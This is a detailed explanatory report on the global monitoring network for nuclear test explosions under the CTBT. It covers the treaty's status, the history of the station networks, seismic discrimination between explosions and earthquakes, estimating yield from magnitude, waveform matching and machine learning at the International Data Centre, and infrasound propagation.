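# Global monitoring for nuclear tests, and whether AI activity could be monitored the same way

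## What does the test ban forbid, and what has been built to watch for violations?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. An organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, builds and runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect any nuclear explosion. This network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), records shaking of the ground, sound in the ocean, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases carried by the wind. The treaty has not entered into force because nine of the states that must ratify it have not done so, and the CTBTO is formally still a Preparatory Commission. The sensors nevertheless work, and according to the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*, they detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea has declared.

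### The scope of the ban

Under Article I, each state party agrees not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The last phrase covers explosions for civil engineering, which a state could otherwise use to disguise a weapons test. The United States and the Soviet Union both once set off nuclear charges to dig craters and free natural gas, and an outside observer cannot reliably tell such a charge from a weapon.

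The ban covers all environments and has no lower threshold, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). Legally, a nuclear explosion equal to a few kilograms of TNT violates the ban as much as one large enough to destroy a city, although states still disagree about what counts as a nuclear explosion at the lowest yields.

Under the CTBT, states may still keep the nuclear weapons they have, model new ones on computers and launch the missiles that would carry them. *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (Persico, 2026) reports that when Tonga ratified the treaty in July 2026, Australia and New Zealand were protesting China's launch of a nuclear-capable missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. The treaty does not cover such launches.

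### Fission, yield and the kiloton

A nuclear weapon gets some or all of its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, in practice those of uranium-235 or plutonium-239. A neutron that strikes such a nucleus can split it into two lighter ones, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Reactor operators hold this chain reaction steady. In a weapon, ordinary explosives drive the material together so fast that the reaction multiplies through dozens of generations in under a microsecond, before the heat blows everything apart. In more advanced weapons, the fission explosion also sets off fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Many of the lighter nuclei left over from fission are radioactive, and some form gases, which is why a network for detecting nuclear explosions includes air samplers as well as seismometers.

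Yield is the energy that an explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. One kiloton, a thousand tons of TNT, is 4.184 trillion joules. Complete fission of a little under 60 grams of uranium or plutonium releases about that much. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima had a yield of roughly 15 kilotons, so less than a kilogram of its uranium underwent fission. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, made a comparison with Hiroshima in a November 2026 interview with Chernenko, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, published by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. He said the network can detect an explosion of 500 tons, a thirtieth of the Hiroshima yield, anywhere on Earth.

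### Why a ban on testing constrains weapons

The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the treaty's purpose as holding back the improvement of existing weapons and ending the development of new types. The reasoning is that no laboratory fully reproduces the temperatures and pressures inside an exploding weapon during the chain reaction, so designers have historically set off the device to find out whether it gives the yield they calculated. Without a test, a military that depends on a new design has to trust the designers' prediction.

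Floyd went further at the United Nations, where he told reporters that a country setting out to build a nuclear weapon could not avoid testing it, and that the whole world would find out (WTOP News, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*, 2026). Taken literally, the claim that a state would need to test is too strong. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design, because the mechanism was simple enough for its builders to trust. The first nuclear test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, was of the more complex plutonium device. A test ban would not reliably stop a state that wanted a crude, heavy uranium bomb, but it does far more to hinder one that wants a fusion weapon or a warhead light enough for a missile.

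The ban also restricts states with long testing records less than it restricts newcomers. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996, when the treaty opened for signature, and the United States and the Soviet Union conducted most of them. The United States and Russia can therefore check computer models against decades of old measurements, which a newcomer cannot do. Since 1996 there have been fewer than a dozen tests, six of them by North Korea. The treaty's supporters credit the ban with the drop. The timing fits, but the Cold War arms race had ended only a few years earlier and must account for some of it.

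### The stations

The treaty lists 321 stations and 16 laboratories, 337 facilities in all, on the territory of 89 countries. The CTBTO counts a station as certified once it meets the technical specifications and the performance criteria of the IMS. The annual report gives the position at the end of 2025:

| Type of facility | Planned | Certified | What it measures | Explosions it chiefly covers |
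|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | Waves in the ground | Underground |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | Waves in the ground | Underground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | Sound in the ocean | Underwater |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | Air-pressure waves too low to hear | Atmospheric |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, noble gases | Atmospheric, or underground and underwater ones that leak |
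| Radionuclide laboratory | 16 | 14 | Samples from the radionuclide stations | As above |

The primary seismic stations send data continuously. The auxiliary stations send recordings when analysts want a closer look at an event the primary stations have detected. The hydroacoustic network is the smallest of the four, with eleven stations. Sound travels efficiently through water, especially through a layer about a kilometre down, where the hydrophones hang, and EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb* describes that layer as the reason so few stations can cover all the oceans.

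The division by environment is less strict than it looks in the table. An explosion under the seabed or in shallow water shakes the ground and sends sound through the sea, and one just below the surface of the land can push the air hard enough for infrasound stations to record it. When two kinds of station record the same event, analysts can determine its location and depth more accurately than with either kind alone. Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations measure the energy released, which gives analysts a time and place within minutes or hours, but a large enough chemical explosion produces waves much like those of a nuclear one. Fission products in the air settle whether the explosion was nuclear, but they arrive days later, wherever the wind carries them, and on their own are little help in finding exactly where they came from. Analysts therefore need both kinds of evidence and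 have to match them.

At the end of 2025, only 26 of the 40 planned noble gas systems (65 per cent) were certified, compared with 91 per cent of stations overall. This gap matters because an underground explosion can trap its radioactive particles in the rock while some of the gas escapes, so noble gases are often the only fission products that reach a distant station.

Certified stations do not send data all the time. Each must be online at least 98 per cent of the time, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026). The CTBTO gives average data availability for 2024 as 97.5 per cent for infrasound, 95.5 for radioactive particles, 87.8 for the primary seismic stations, 87.3 for noble gases, and between 84 and 85 for the hydroacoustic and auxiliary seismic networks. All of these averages fall short of 98, four of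 them by more than ten points. The hydroacoustic figure needs some care, because that network has only eleven stations and losing one for a year lowers the average by nine points.

### From a station to a national data centre

The newest station, IS54, is an infrasound array at Palmer Station, a US research base near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula. A team from the University of Alaska Fairbanks ferried about eight tons of equipment there by sea, including 7,000 pounds of batteries, because the station is hard to resupply with fuel and has to run on solar power. The array has four sites, each with lines radiating from hubs to reduce wind noise. A pressure wave crossing the array reaches the four sites at slightly different times, and analysts can use those differences to work out the direction it came from.

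The station sends its measurements in real time over the Global Communications Infrastructure, a closed network of satellite, land and broadband links that reaches more than 100 countries and territories. The network carries them to the International Data Centre (IDC), inside the CTBTO's headquarters in Vienna. There, software searches the data for signals that stand out from the background and tries to match those from different stations to a common source. If pressure waves recorded at Palmer and at stations in South America are consistent with a single time and place of origin, the software lists an event. Analysts then check the list, remove false matches, and correct times and locations. Radionuclide stations send spectra, which record the radiation a sample gave off, and the IDC combines these with weather data to estimate where the air had been.

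The IDC distributes about 14 terabytes of raw data and its own bulletins a year to national data centres, one in each participating country. Norway's, for example, is the seismological institute NORSAR. Staff at these centres can rerun the analysis with CTBTO software and add recordings from national or university stations outside the IMS. Governments decide whether an event was a nuclear test, so a state that distrusts the bulletin needs its own people who can interpret the data.

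### How the treaty and the network came about

Scientists debated how to detect nuclear tests long before there was a treaty to verify. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva and concluded that 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships could monitor a ban on explosions down to a few kilotons. New American measurements soon made that look optimistic for underground tests, because small ones were hard to tell from earthquakes.

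*30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, traces the first test ban agreement to public protest over the health effects of fallout. That agreement, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It left underground tests legal because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a ban on them would need. Testing moved underground and continued for three decades. The Soviet Union conducted 456 tests in total at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, before the site closed in 1991.

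In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, mostly seismologists, to work out how countries could pool their recordings. The group ran worldwide exchanges of data in 1984 and 1991, so when negotiations on a full ban opened in 1994, the delegates had the outline of a system that the group had already tested. The group began a third exchange in 1995, with a trial data centre in Virginia that became the model for the IDC.

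The talks ended in August 1996 without the unanimity that the conference's rules required. India, the main objector, wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament and complained that the established nuclear powers could keep improving their weapons by simulation. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. Seventy-one states signed on the first day, 24 September. Bill Clinton signed with the pen that John F. Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

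The Preparatory Commission's secretariat started work in March 1997. When North Korea held its first nuclear test in October 2006, less than two thirds of the network was operating. By February 2008, the CTBTO (2008) counted 225 certified facilities. The 300th was certified in 2019 (*CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*). The pace then dropped sharply. Matangi Tonga (2026), a Tongan news site, gave the total as 307 in July 2026, seven more in over six years. IS54 was certified on 5 October, which brings the total to 308 if nothing else has changed since July.

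Of the 28 stations still without certification at the end of 2025, eight had been built, two were under construction, five were in contract negotiations, and 13 had not been started. The CTBTO credits political agreements with host states for the progress on stalled stations, which suggests that much of the remaining gap is due to a lack of permission rather than engineering problems.

### The legal position at the end of 2026

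By November 2026 the treaty had 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT"). Only 196 states could join, so membership is close to universal. But the treaty takes effect only 180 days after all 44 states listed in Annex 2 have ratified it. These states took part in the final stage of the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time.

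Thirty-five of the 44 states whose ratification is required have ratified the treaty. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the other nine. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the United States, whose government had said during Donald Trump's first term that it would not seek ratification. Floyd expects another state to ratify by early 2027, but the treaty cannot enter into force until all nine have ratified.

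Even before the treaty enters into force, the general law of treaties bars a state that has signed it from defeating its object and purpose, unless the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. IPPNW says all the signatories are compliant. The US government disagrees and has accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such accusations, but only once it is in force. About 250 experts rehearsed an inspection in the Namibian desert in November 2026, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026).

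The Preparatory Commission can operate the monitoring network provisionally, before the treaty enters into force. Russia hosts 32 of the 337 facilities. The last of the 32 was certified in December 2023, shortly after Russia withdrew its ratification, and according to Floyd the Russian stations still send their data to Vienna.

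## How do seismic stations find an underground explosion and tell it from an earthquake?

Rock hides the flash of a buried explosion and can trap its radioactivity, but it carries vibrations for thousands of kilometres. That is why seismic stations make up more than half of the planned IMS. They also record earthquakes and large quarry blasts, so someone has to work out what kind of source produced a signal.

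Explosions and earthquakes both send two types of wave through the Earth's interior. P waves squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel and arrive first. S waves shake the rock from side to side and travel at a little under 60 per cent of the speed of P waves. Slower waves spread along the surface. By the time the waves from a small explosion reach another continent, they may move the ground by only a few billionths of a metre.

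### Picking a signal out of the noise

Wind, traffic and ocean swell keep the ground in constant motion, so detection software looks for a sudden change. It keeps two running averages of the amplitude, a short-term average (STA) over roughly a second and a long-term average (LTA) over roughly a minute. The LTA tracks the level of background noise. When a wave arrives, the STA jumps while the LTA barely changes, and the software records a detection once STA/LTA passes a set threshold.

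Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, calls this detector robust because it makes no assumption about the shape of the signal. It works equally well for an earthquake in Chile and a blast in Siberia. But it ignores everything about a signal except its strength. Filtering partly makes up for this. Ocean noise is strongest at periods of several seconds, while the P waves from a small explosion have much of their energy above one cycle per second (1 Hz), so the software tries several frequency bands and looks for one in which the signal stands out from the noise.

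A seismic array can detect weaker signals than a single sensor. It is a group of sensors spread over an area, from a few hundred metres to about 40 km across in the IMS. A wave reaches the sensors at slightly different times, as at the infrasound array at Palmer Station. If an analyst shifts the recordings by the right delays and adds them, the signal from N sensors lines up and becomes N times as large. Random noise sometimes adds and sometimes cancels, so it grows only by √N. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by a factor of √N. With sixteen sensors, that is a factor of 4, or 0.6 of a magnitude unit. Analysts can also use the delays to work out the direction of the source and, much better than with a single sensor, how steeply the wave rose through the Earth.

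The square root is an upper limit because the geology under the array bends real wavefronts slightly, so the recordings never line up perfectly. Noise at neighbouring sensors is also partly alike, and the shared part does not cancel. Conditions are worst after a very large earthquake, whose waves swamp all other signals. According to *Seismic noise suppression* (Kitov, 2026), such an earthquake effectively blinds the IMS for several minutes, over an area that can extend for thousands of kilometres. The network's sensitivity also varies a good deal between continents, because 26 of its 34 seismic arrays are in Eurasia.

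### From arrivals to an event

IDC software matches detections from different stations to one source, a step seismologists call association. The software produces three successive Standard Event Lists, SEL1 to SEL3, as more data arrive.

To locate an event, the software solves for four unknowns: latitude, longitude, depth and the time at which the event began. Each arrival supplies one equation:

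arrival time = origin time + travel time (distance, depth)

The software calculates the travel time from a model of how fast waves move at each depth in the Earth. A P wave takes about ten minutes to reach a station 60 degrees away, a sixth of the way around the globe. At that distance, an extra second corresponds to about 16 km, so small errors in the model or in reading an arrival shift the estimated location by kilometres. The software searches for the location with the smallest overall mismatch between predicted and recorded arrival times.

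The IDC shows the remaining uncertainty as an ellipse on the map, which should contain the true location with 90 per cent probability. For three earthquakes near Japan that Kitov lists, with magnitudes from 5.2 to 6.1, the ellipses have semi-axes between 6 and 10.5 km and areas between about 130 and 260 square kilometres. These areas are well below the 1,000 square kilometres that the treaty allows for an on-site inspection. However, each location was calculated from at least 66 arrivals, and a small explosion that only four or five stations record has a much larger ellipse.

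Automatic association makes many mistakes. Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, found that analysts rejected more than 58 per cent of the automatic events in their data. The stations are far apart and most weak events reach only a few of them, so the software can easily combine unrelated signals into an event that never happened. The software checks whether the detections fit together but traditionally ignores the stations that detected nothing.

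### What the analysts change

Human analysts do consider stations that recorded nothing. If a sensitive station close to a proposed event was working normally and recorded nothing, the event is probably false. Analysts also correct times and locations, move arrivals from one event to another, and search for events that the software missed. The result is the Late Event Bulletin. Events in it that meet the IDC's formal quality criteria, including detection by at least three primary stations, go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB).

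Kitov estimates that only about 60 per cent of the events in the REB started as entries in SEL3. Analysts found the rest by other means, including scanning the recordings from scratch. So the automatic lists leave out many real events, even though they contain too many entries overall. In *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, Ali, Alamneh and Rambolamanana (2025) also found that scanning makes the bulletins considerably more complete, and they want better automatic processing to reduce the need for it.

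Analysts are much better at rejecting false events than at finding every real one. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) compared the analysts' Late Event Bulletin for the western United States with a catalogue from a far denser set of sensors. Nearly every event in the bulletin was real, but the bulletin contained only 9 per cent of the events in the denser catalogue. Many of the missing events were very small, and the IMS was not designed to catalogue every tremor. Still, the absence of an event from the REB does not show that nothing happened.

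### Telling explosions from earthquakes

*Identifying Misformed Events Using Classification Techniques and Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores* reports 717,000 events in the Late Event Bulletin between July 2004 and October 2023, or about a hundred a day. Almost all are natural. Seismologists have several physical tests to identify the explosions, and the most useful one for small events compares P waves with S waves.

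An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions. In perfectly uniform rock, this would produce only P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which produces strong S waves. *Body-Wave Methods of Distinguishing between Explosions, Collapses, and Earthquakes* (Walter, Dodge and colleagues, 2018) compares a 138-kiloton US nuclear test in Nevada, named Atrisco, with a nearby earthquake of the same magnitude, 5.7. A station in Utah about 300 km away recorded a strong Lg wave (S-wave energy trapped in the Earth's crust) from the earthquake, but no visible Lg wave from the explosion. The same method, using frequencies of 2 to 4 Hz at a station in north-eastern China, separated all six declared North Korean tests from earthquakes in the region.

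The P/S ratio works much less well below about 2 Hz, because explosions produce some S waves in practice. This happens when P waves and surface waves scatter off irregularities in the rock and partly turn into S waves, and when existing cracks slip under the pressure. Seismologists do not fully understand these processes and cannot reliably predict the ratio for a new site. Some very deeply buried Soviet tests had ratios closer to those of earthquakes, but the North Korean results are encouraging because some of those tests were also deep for their size.

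Thin oceanic crust can block Lg waves, so an explosion and an earthquake may look alike if the waves cross a sea. Walter and colleagues therefore left out events whose waves crossed the deep part of the Sea of Japan and corrected the others for the energy lost along the way.

For smaller events, the nearest stations may be the only ones with a usable signal, and the ratio is less dependable at short distances. *Analysis of Seismic P/S Ratios From Chemical Explosions* reports that the method is effective beyond 200 km, but that at shorter distances some stations separate explosions from earthquakes and many do not. *Investigating the Effectiveness of P/S Amplitude Ratios for Local Distance Event Discrimination*, which used chemical explosions in Nevada, found that averaging over a network improved the results above 6 Hz. *Seismic discrimination of controlled explosions and earthquakes*, a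 study in a volcanic region, used the median over a dense array and correctly classified at least 98 per cent of explosions with at most 6.3 per cent false alarms. The IMS aims only for three primary stations within 20 degrees, about 2,200 km, of any point on the continents, so governments depend mostly on stations outside it for close-range work.

An older test compares two magnitudes. Body-wave magnitude (mb) is measured from P waves with a period of about one second, and surface-wave magnitude (Ms) from surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds. An earthquake breaks a larger area over a longer time than an explosion with the same mb, so it usually produces stronger surface waves. The Atrisco explosion had an mb of 5.7 and an Ms of only 4.2.

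This comparison worked poorly on the North Korean tests, some of which had larger surface waves than seismologists expected. Burial depth is one likely reason. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (Howe, Ekström and Richards, 2020) re-analyzed Soviet tests and inferred that shallow explosions push harder vertically than horizontally, while deeper ones push more evenly, and that this difference changes the surface waves. The comparison is also a problem for small events, because their surface waves are too weak to detect above the noise.

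Depth alone can sometimes rule out an explosion. Nobody has exploded a nuclear device more than a few kilometres down, so an event at 20 km is natural. The best evidence of depth comes from waves that first travel upward, reflect off the ground above the source and then follow the direct P wave to the station. The longer the delay between the two, the deeper the source. These reflections are often too weak to read. The IDC requires at least three of them for a reliable depth and otherwise usually fixes the event at the surface. Kitov (2026), in *Low-magnitude seismic activity between the Kamchatka July 20 and July 29, 2025*, examined 640 earthquakes near Kamchatka from those ten days and found reliable depths for only 18. "Depth 0 km" in the bulletin often means that the depth is unknown.

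Seismologists can also look at which way the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the first movement at every station should be up and away from the source. An earthquake pushes toward some stations and pulls away from others. A clear pull at even one station is evidence against a simple explosion. But noise often hides the first movement of a weak signal, and a handful of stations may all lie where an earthquake pushes.

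A moment tensor describes the source as a set of forces, using the whole waveform instead of just the first movement. Analysts adjust those forces until a computer model reproduces the recordings. For an explosion, the best fit is an equal outward push along all three axes. For slip on a fault, outward and inward forces balance, a pattern called a double couple. The method is very effective for larger events, but it relies on fairly long waves and an accurate model of the rock between the source and the station. According to Walter and colleagues, it becomes difficult below about magnitude 3.5, which is roughly where the magnitude comparison also becomes difficult.

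The IDC runs some of these tests automatically on events of mb 3.5 and above. It removes an event from its screened bulletin if the depth, the surface waves, the P/S ratio or the recordings from the ocean clearly indicate a natural source. Many events stay in the bulletin because the data are too poor to run the tests, so an event that stays is not necessarily suspicious.

### Mining blasts and collapsing cavities

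The discrimination methods separate explosions from earthquakes, but most explosions are chemical. When diplomats were negotiating the treaty, some experts feared that mining would overwhelm the network. Mining and construction worldwide used about five million tons of explosives a year, and a few hundred blasts exceeded a kiloton each. If those blasts had shaken the ground as strongly as nuclear tests of the same size, they would have produced hundreds of events a year above magnitude 4.5.

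Seismologists detected about a hundred times fewer blasts than the feared total. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, explained the difference by comparing blasts of known size with the strongest signal an explosion of that size can produce in hard rock. Mining blasts were typically 1.5 to 2 magnitude units weaker than that maximum. To break rock, miners divide the charge among many holes and fire them in sequence with short delays, so the waves do not add up to one strong pulse. By the study's formula, a one-kiloton mining blast therefore produces a signal about as strong as that of a single well-buried charge of 2 to 9 tons.

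In a few places, however, blasts of several hundred tons fell only about half a magnitude unit short, and these deserve special attention from monitors. Khalturin and colleagues also found no systematic difference between the strongest signals from chemical and nuclear explosions of the same size, so seismic data alone cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear.

Seismic stations also record collapses, both of mines and of the cavities left by nuclear tests. An underground nuclear explosion vaporises the rock around it, and the roof of the resulting cavity may fall minutes or days later. Atrisco's cavity collapsed after about 20 minutes, producing an event of mb 4.0 and a crater 359 metres wide. The P/S ratio can't separate collapses from earthquakes reliably, since the collapse that followed North Korea's 2017 test has a ratio like an earthquake's. But a collapse has less high-frequency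 energy, and its surface waves start in the opposite direction from an explosion's because the rock moves inward. Walter and colleagues identified the North Korean collapse by comparing S waves at 1–2 Hz with S waves at 2–4 Hz. Used together, this ratio and the P/S ratio distinguish explosions, earthquakes and collapses.

### An earthquake near China's test site

On 27 February 2022, an event of mb 4.8 occurred close to Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site in Xinjiang. Its location alone would make an analyst suspicious. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) applied most of the tests described above to the event.

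They first located the event together with past nuclear tests whose positions were well known. Any error in the travel-time model along the path to a given station affects all these events almost equally, so the distances between them are more accurate than any one absolute position. The event was about 25 km north-west of the area where China tested in tunnels. Its waveforms looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of the historical explosions.

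The moment tensor was 72 per cent double couple, with almost no overall outward push, and showed one block of rock being forced up over another. That fits the faults visible in the local landscape. The estimated depth was 20 to 25 km, and reflected waves recorded in Alaska agreed with it. The signal was strong in central Asia and Alaska but weaker in China, Europe and Australia, probably because the slip sent more energy in some directions than in others. A simple explosion would have radiated energy more evenly.

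Gibbons and colleagues concluded that the event was a natural earthquake. The depth is the most persuasive evidence, since no one could have placed a bomb there, and it came from two methods. A routine catalogue would have helped much less. EMSC (2022), a European earthquake information service, lists the event at a depth of 10 km, which agencies often assign when they lack good depth data, and about 12 km from the study's location. At mb 4.8, the event was large enough for every test to work, but for an event of mb 3, the moment tensor and the reflected waves would probably have been missing.

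### From magnitude to yield

If an event was an explosion, governments want to know how large it was. To calculate mb, analysts divide the amplitude of the P wave by its period, take the logarithm and add a correction for distance and depth. One unit of magnitude corresponds to a tenfold change in amplitude. Turning this into a yield requires explosions of known size, and the main calibration for stable hard rock comes from Semipalatinsk, the former Soviet site in Kazakhstan:

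mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, with the yield Y in kilotons

Khalturin and colleagues credit this relation to a 1992 study by Frode Ringdal and colleagues. For well-buried explosions below the water table in Nevada, they cite a relation that John Murphy published in 1981:

mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

| Yield | mb at Semipalatinsk | mb in Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 3.92 |
| 10 kilotons | 5.20 | 4.73 |
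| 100 kilotons | 5.95 | 5.54 |

The same explosion thus measures about half a magnitude unit less in Nevada than in Kazakhstan. The upper mantle under the western United States is hotter and absorbs more of the short-period waves, while the old, cold rock under Kazakhstan lets them through. This difference has a large effect on the estimated yield. If the Lop Nor event of mb 4.8 had been an explosion, the Semipalatinsk relation would give a yield of 2.9 kilotons and the Nevada relation 12 kilotons. Even an error of 0.1 in the constant of the Semipalatinsk relation changes the estimate by about 36 per cent.

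This was also a political problem during the Cold War. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. A Soviet test of exactly that size would have had an mb of about 6.1, and an American analyst who applied the Nevada relation would have calculated roughly 470 kilotons, which would have looked like a gross violation.

Seismologists are still refining the calibrations. Peacock (2026), in *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, derived a new relation from Soviet civil explosions in solid rock, leaving out those in cavities or near the surface. Correcting some of the locations by up to 90 km did not change the magnitudes to one decimal place, so an error in location has little effect on a yield estimate. Uncertainty about the rock has a much larger effect. At a site with no earlier tests of known yield, an analyst has to use the constant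 from a site with similar geology. Surface waves do not easily solve this problem, because y

ields estimated from surface-wave magnitude (Ms) are poor, which Howe and colleagues link to the effects of burial depth.

### Matching signals to earlier events

Waveform cross-correlation, or template matching, makes use of the information that the STA/LTA detector throws away. Two events at nearly the same place send their waves through the same rock to the same station, so the recordings have almost the same wiggles even if one event is much smaller. An analyst takes the recording of a known event, called the master event, and slides it along the continuous data. At each position, a computer multiplies the template x by the data y point by point and calculates the correlation coefficient:

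CC = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²)

A value of 1 means the template and the data have exactly the same shape, even if their sizes differ, and a value near 0 means they have nothing in common. If the data contain a weak copy of the template, the products are mostly positive and add up, whereas random noise gives positive and negative products that largely cancel. The method can therefore find a signal too weak to see in the recording. In a test with artificial noise at a station in Australia, Kitov still detected an earthquake when the noise was about ten times as large as the signal.

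The gain in practice is also about tenfold, or one magnitude unit, according to Kitov. Earthquakes become roughly ten times more common with each unit down in magnitude, so this brings in many more events. In several trials, IDC analysts reviewed lists produced by template matching and found 50 to 100 per cent more events that met the standards of the REB. Some of the missed events were not weak. One trial, described in *International Data Centre* (2012), found 16 events that six or seven stations had recorded. Kitov and his co-workers developed the method for the IDC and ran much of this research, so an independent group has good reason to repeat it. However, the counts are based on judgments by trained analysts applying the ordinary rules.

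The main limitation of template matching is that it needs an earlier event nearby. As two sources get farther apart, their waves cross different rock and the recordings stop matching. The new event must lie within several kilometres of the old one for a station up to a couple of thousand kilometres away, or within a few tens of kilometres for more distant stations. The method therefore works well for watching a known test site, where old explosions serve as templates, but poorly for finding a first test somewhere new with little seismic activity. Arrays make matching stricter still, because a signal from another direction reaches the sensors in a different order.

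Noise can also make the method fail. After a great earthquake, the background noise consists of aftershock waves that resemble the template. Kitov got better results in such cases by adding random noise to the recordings before correlating them, which reduces the resemblance. He has also applied the method to the area around Lop Nor for 22 June 2020, the date of an alleged Chinese test.

### Machine learning at the data centre

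The IDC uses a statistical program called NET-VISA alongside its older association software. NET-VISA models how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size and location, then searches for the set of events that best explains which stations detected a signal and which did not. In early tests, it missed about 60 per cent fewer events than the older software. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025) report in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* that its events now go into the Standard Event Lists. They are preparing a version that learns the typical behaviour of stations from five to ten years of data.

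Cohen and colleagues have used a similar idea to remove false events. They used the analysts' bulletin to estimate the probability that each station detects an event, given the event's location, depth and magnitude. If a proposed event is real and a station had a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, there is only a 5 per cent chance that the station recorded nothing. The chance that three such stations all recorded nothing is about one in 8,000, if their detections are independent. A classifier combines scores based on these probabilities with checks on arrival times and amplitudes.

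They tested the classifier on a year of SEL1 data from 2022 and 2023 that they had not used to train it. It caught 72 per cent of the false events and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the real ones. A stricter setting wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the real events and still caught 45 per cent of the false ones. About 42 per cent of the SEL1 entries in their data were real, so the first setting would remove about 418 false events and 21 real ones from every 1,000 entries.

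That would be a good trade for an earthquake catalogue, but in treaty monitoring one of the 21 might be a nuclear test. The classifier therefore makes more sense as an aid to analysts than as an automatic filter. *Improved Automatic Seismic Bulletins Via Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores for Classification* suggests the same role. Real events with low scores often contained mistakes, such as an arrival assigned to the wrong event, and the score helped to find them. An analyst can also see which station lowered a score, which makes the decision easier to defend to a government that disputes it.

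Deep learning could replace the STA/LTA detector, but it is uncertain whether it works in regions it wasn't trained on. In *Survey in Deep Learning Approaches for Local to Teleseismic Earthquake Detection*, Abdel Rehem and Arora trained neural networks on a set of about 800,000 recordings and kept those from Japan for testing. In one version of their poster for the CTBTO's 2025 science conference, the networks did worse than STA/LTA on the Japanese data. In a later version, Abdel Rehem and Arora report that the networks did better there too. An independent test on other regions would help to resolve this. The question matters because a state that wanted to hide an explosion would have good reason to choose a place with few past events for a network to learn from.

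## What do listening stations in the air and the sea add?

Seismic stations are poor at detecting explosions above ground, because most of the energy never enters the rock. Explosions at sea may be thousands of kilometres from the nearest seismometer. But air and seawater both carry low-frequency sound over great distances, and the IMS has separate stations for each.

### Microbarometers and the wind

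Infrasound is sound below about 20 Hz, too low for people to hear. *In situ calibration of atmospheric-infrasound sensors* gives the range of interest for the IMS as about 0.01 to 10 Hz, so one cycle lasts from about a tenth of a second to 100 seconds. Air absorbs these waves much less than it absorbs audible sound, so they travel farther. Stations record them with microbarometers, pressure gauges that respond to changes of well under one pascal. Normal air pressure is about 100,000 pascals.

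Wind also carries eddies that change the pressure at the sensor, often by more than the signal does. Acoustics Today (2021) calls this noise the primary limit on detection. To reduce this noise, all IMS infrasound stations use arrays of pipes that connect the microbarometer to many inlets spread over the ground. Small eddies press on different inlets at different moments, so their effects largely cancel when the pipes combine them. A 1 Hz sound wave is about 340 metres long, so it reaches all the inlets almost at once and passes through nearly unchanged. *Comparison and Validation of Acoustic Response Models* (Marty, Denis and colleagues) describes the performance of these arrays as tightly linked to what the network can detect.

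A typical IMS pipe array is 18 metres across (Green, Nippress and colleagues, 2021, *Identifying suitable time periods for infrasound measurement system response estimation*). Slower noise comes from larger eddies and needs a larger array to filter it. At the IMS station in Piñon Flat, California, some arrays are 70 metres across. The pipes also alter the signal somewhat, so engineers have to calibrate the sensor and its pipes together on site against a reference sensor.

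Each station has four to eight of these gauges, usually spread over a kilometre or more. Software compares the recordings in pairs to find waves that cross the whole array. As with a seismic array, the delays between gauges show the wave's direction and how steeply it arrives.

### Why detection depends on the season

Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold air, and it bends toward the slower layer. Air usually gets colder with height for about the first ten kilometres, which makes sound from the ground curve upward. In the stratosphere, ozone absorbs sunlight and the air gets warmer again, up to about 50 km. If sound travels at least as fast up there as at the ground, the waves curve back down, bounce off the surface and climb again. They can repeat this for thousands of kilometres with little loss.

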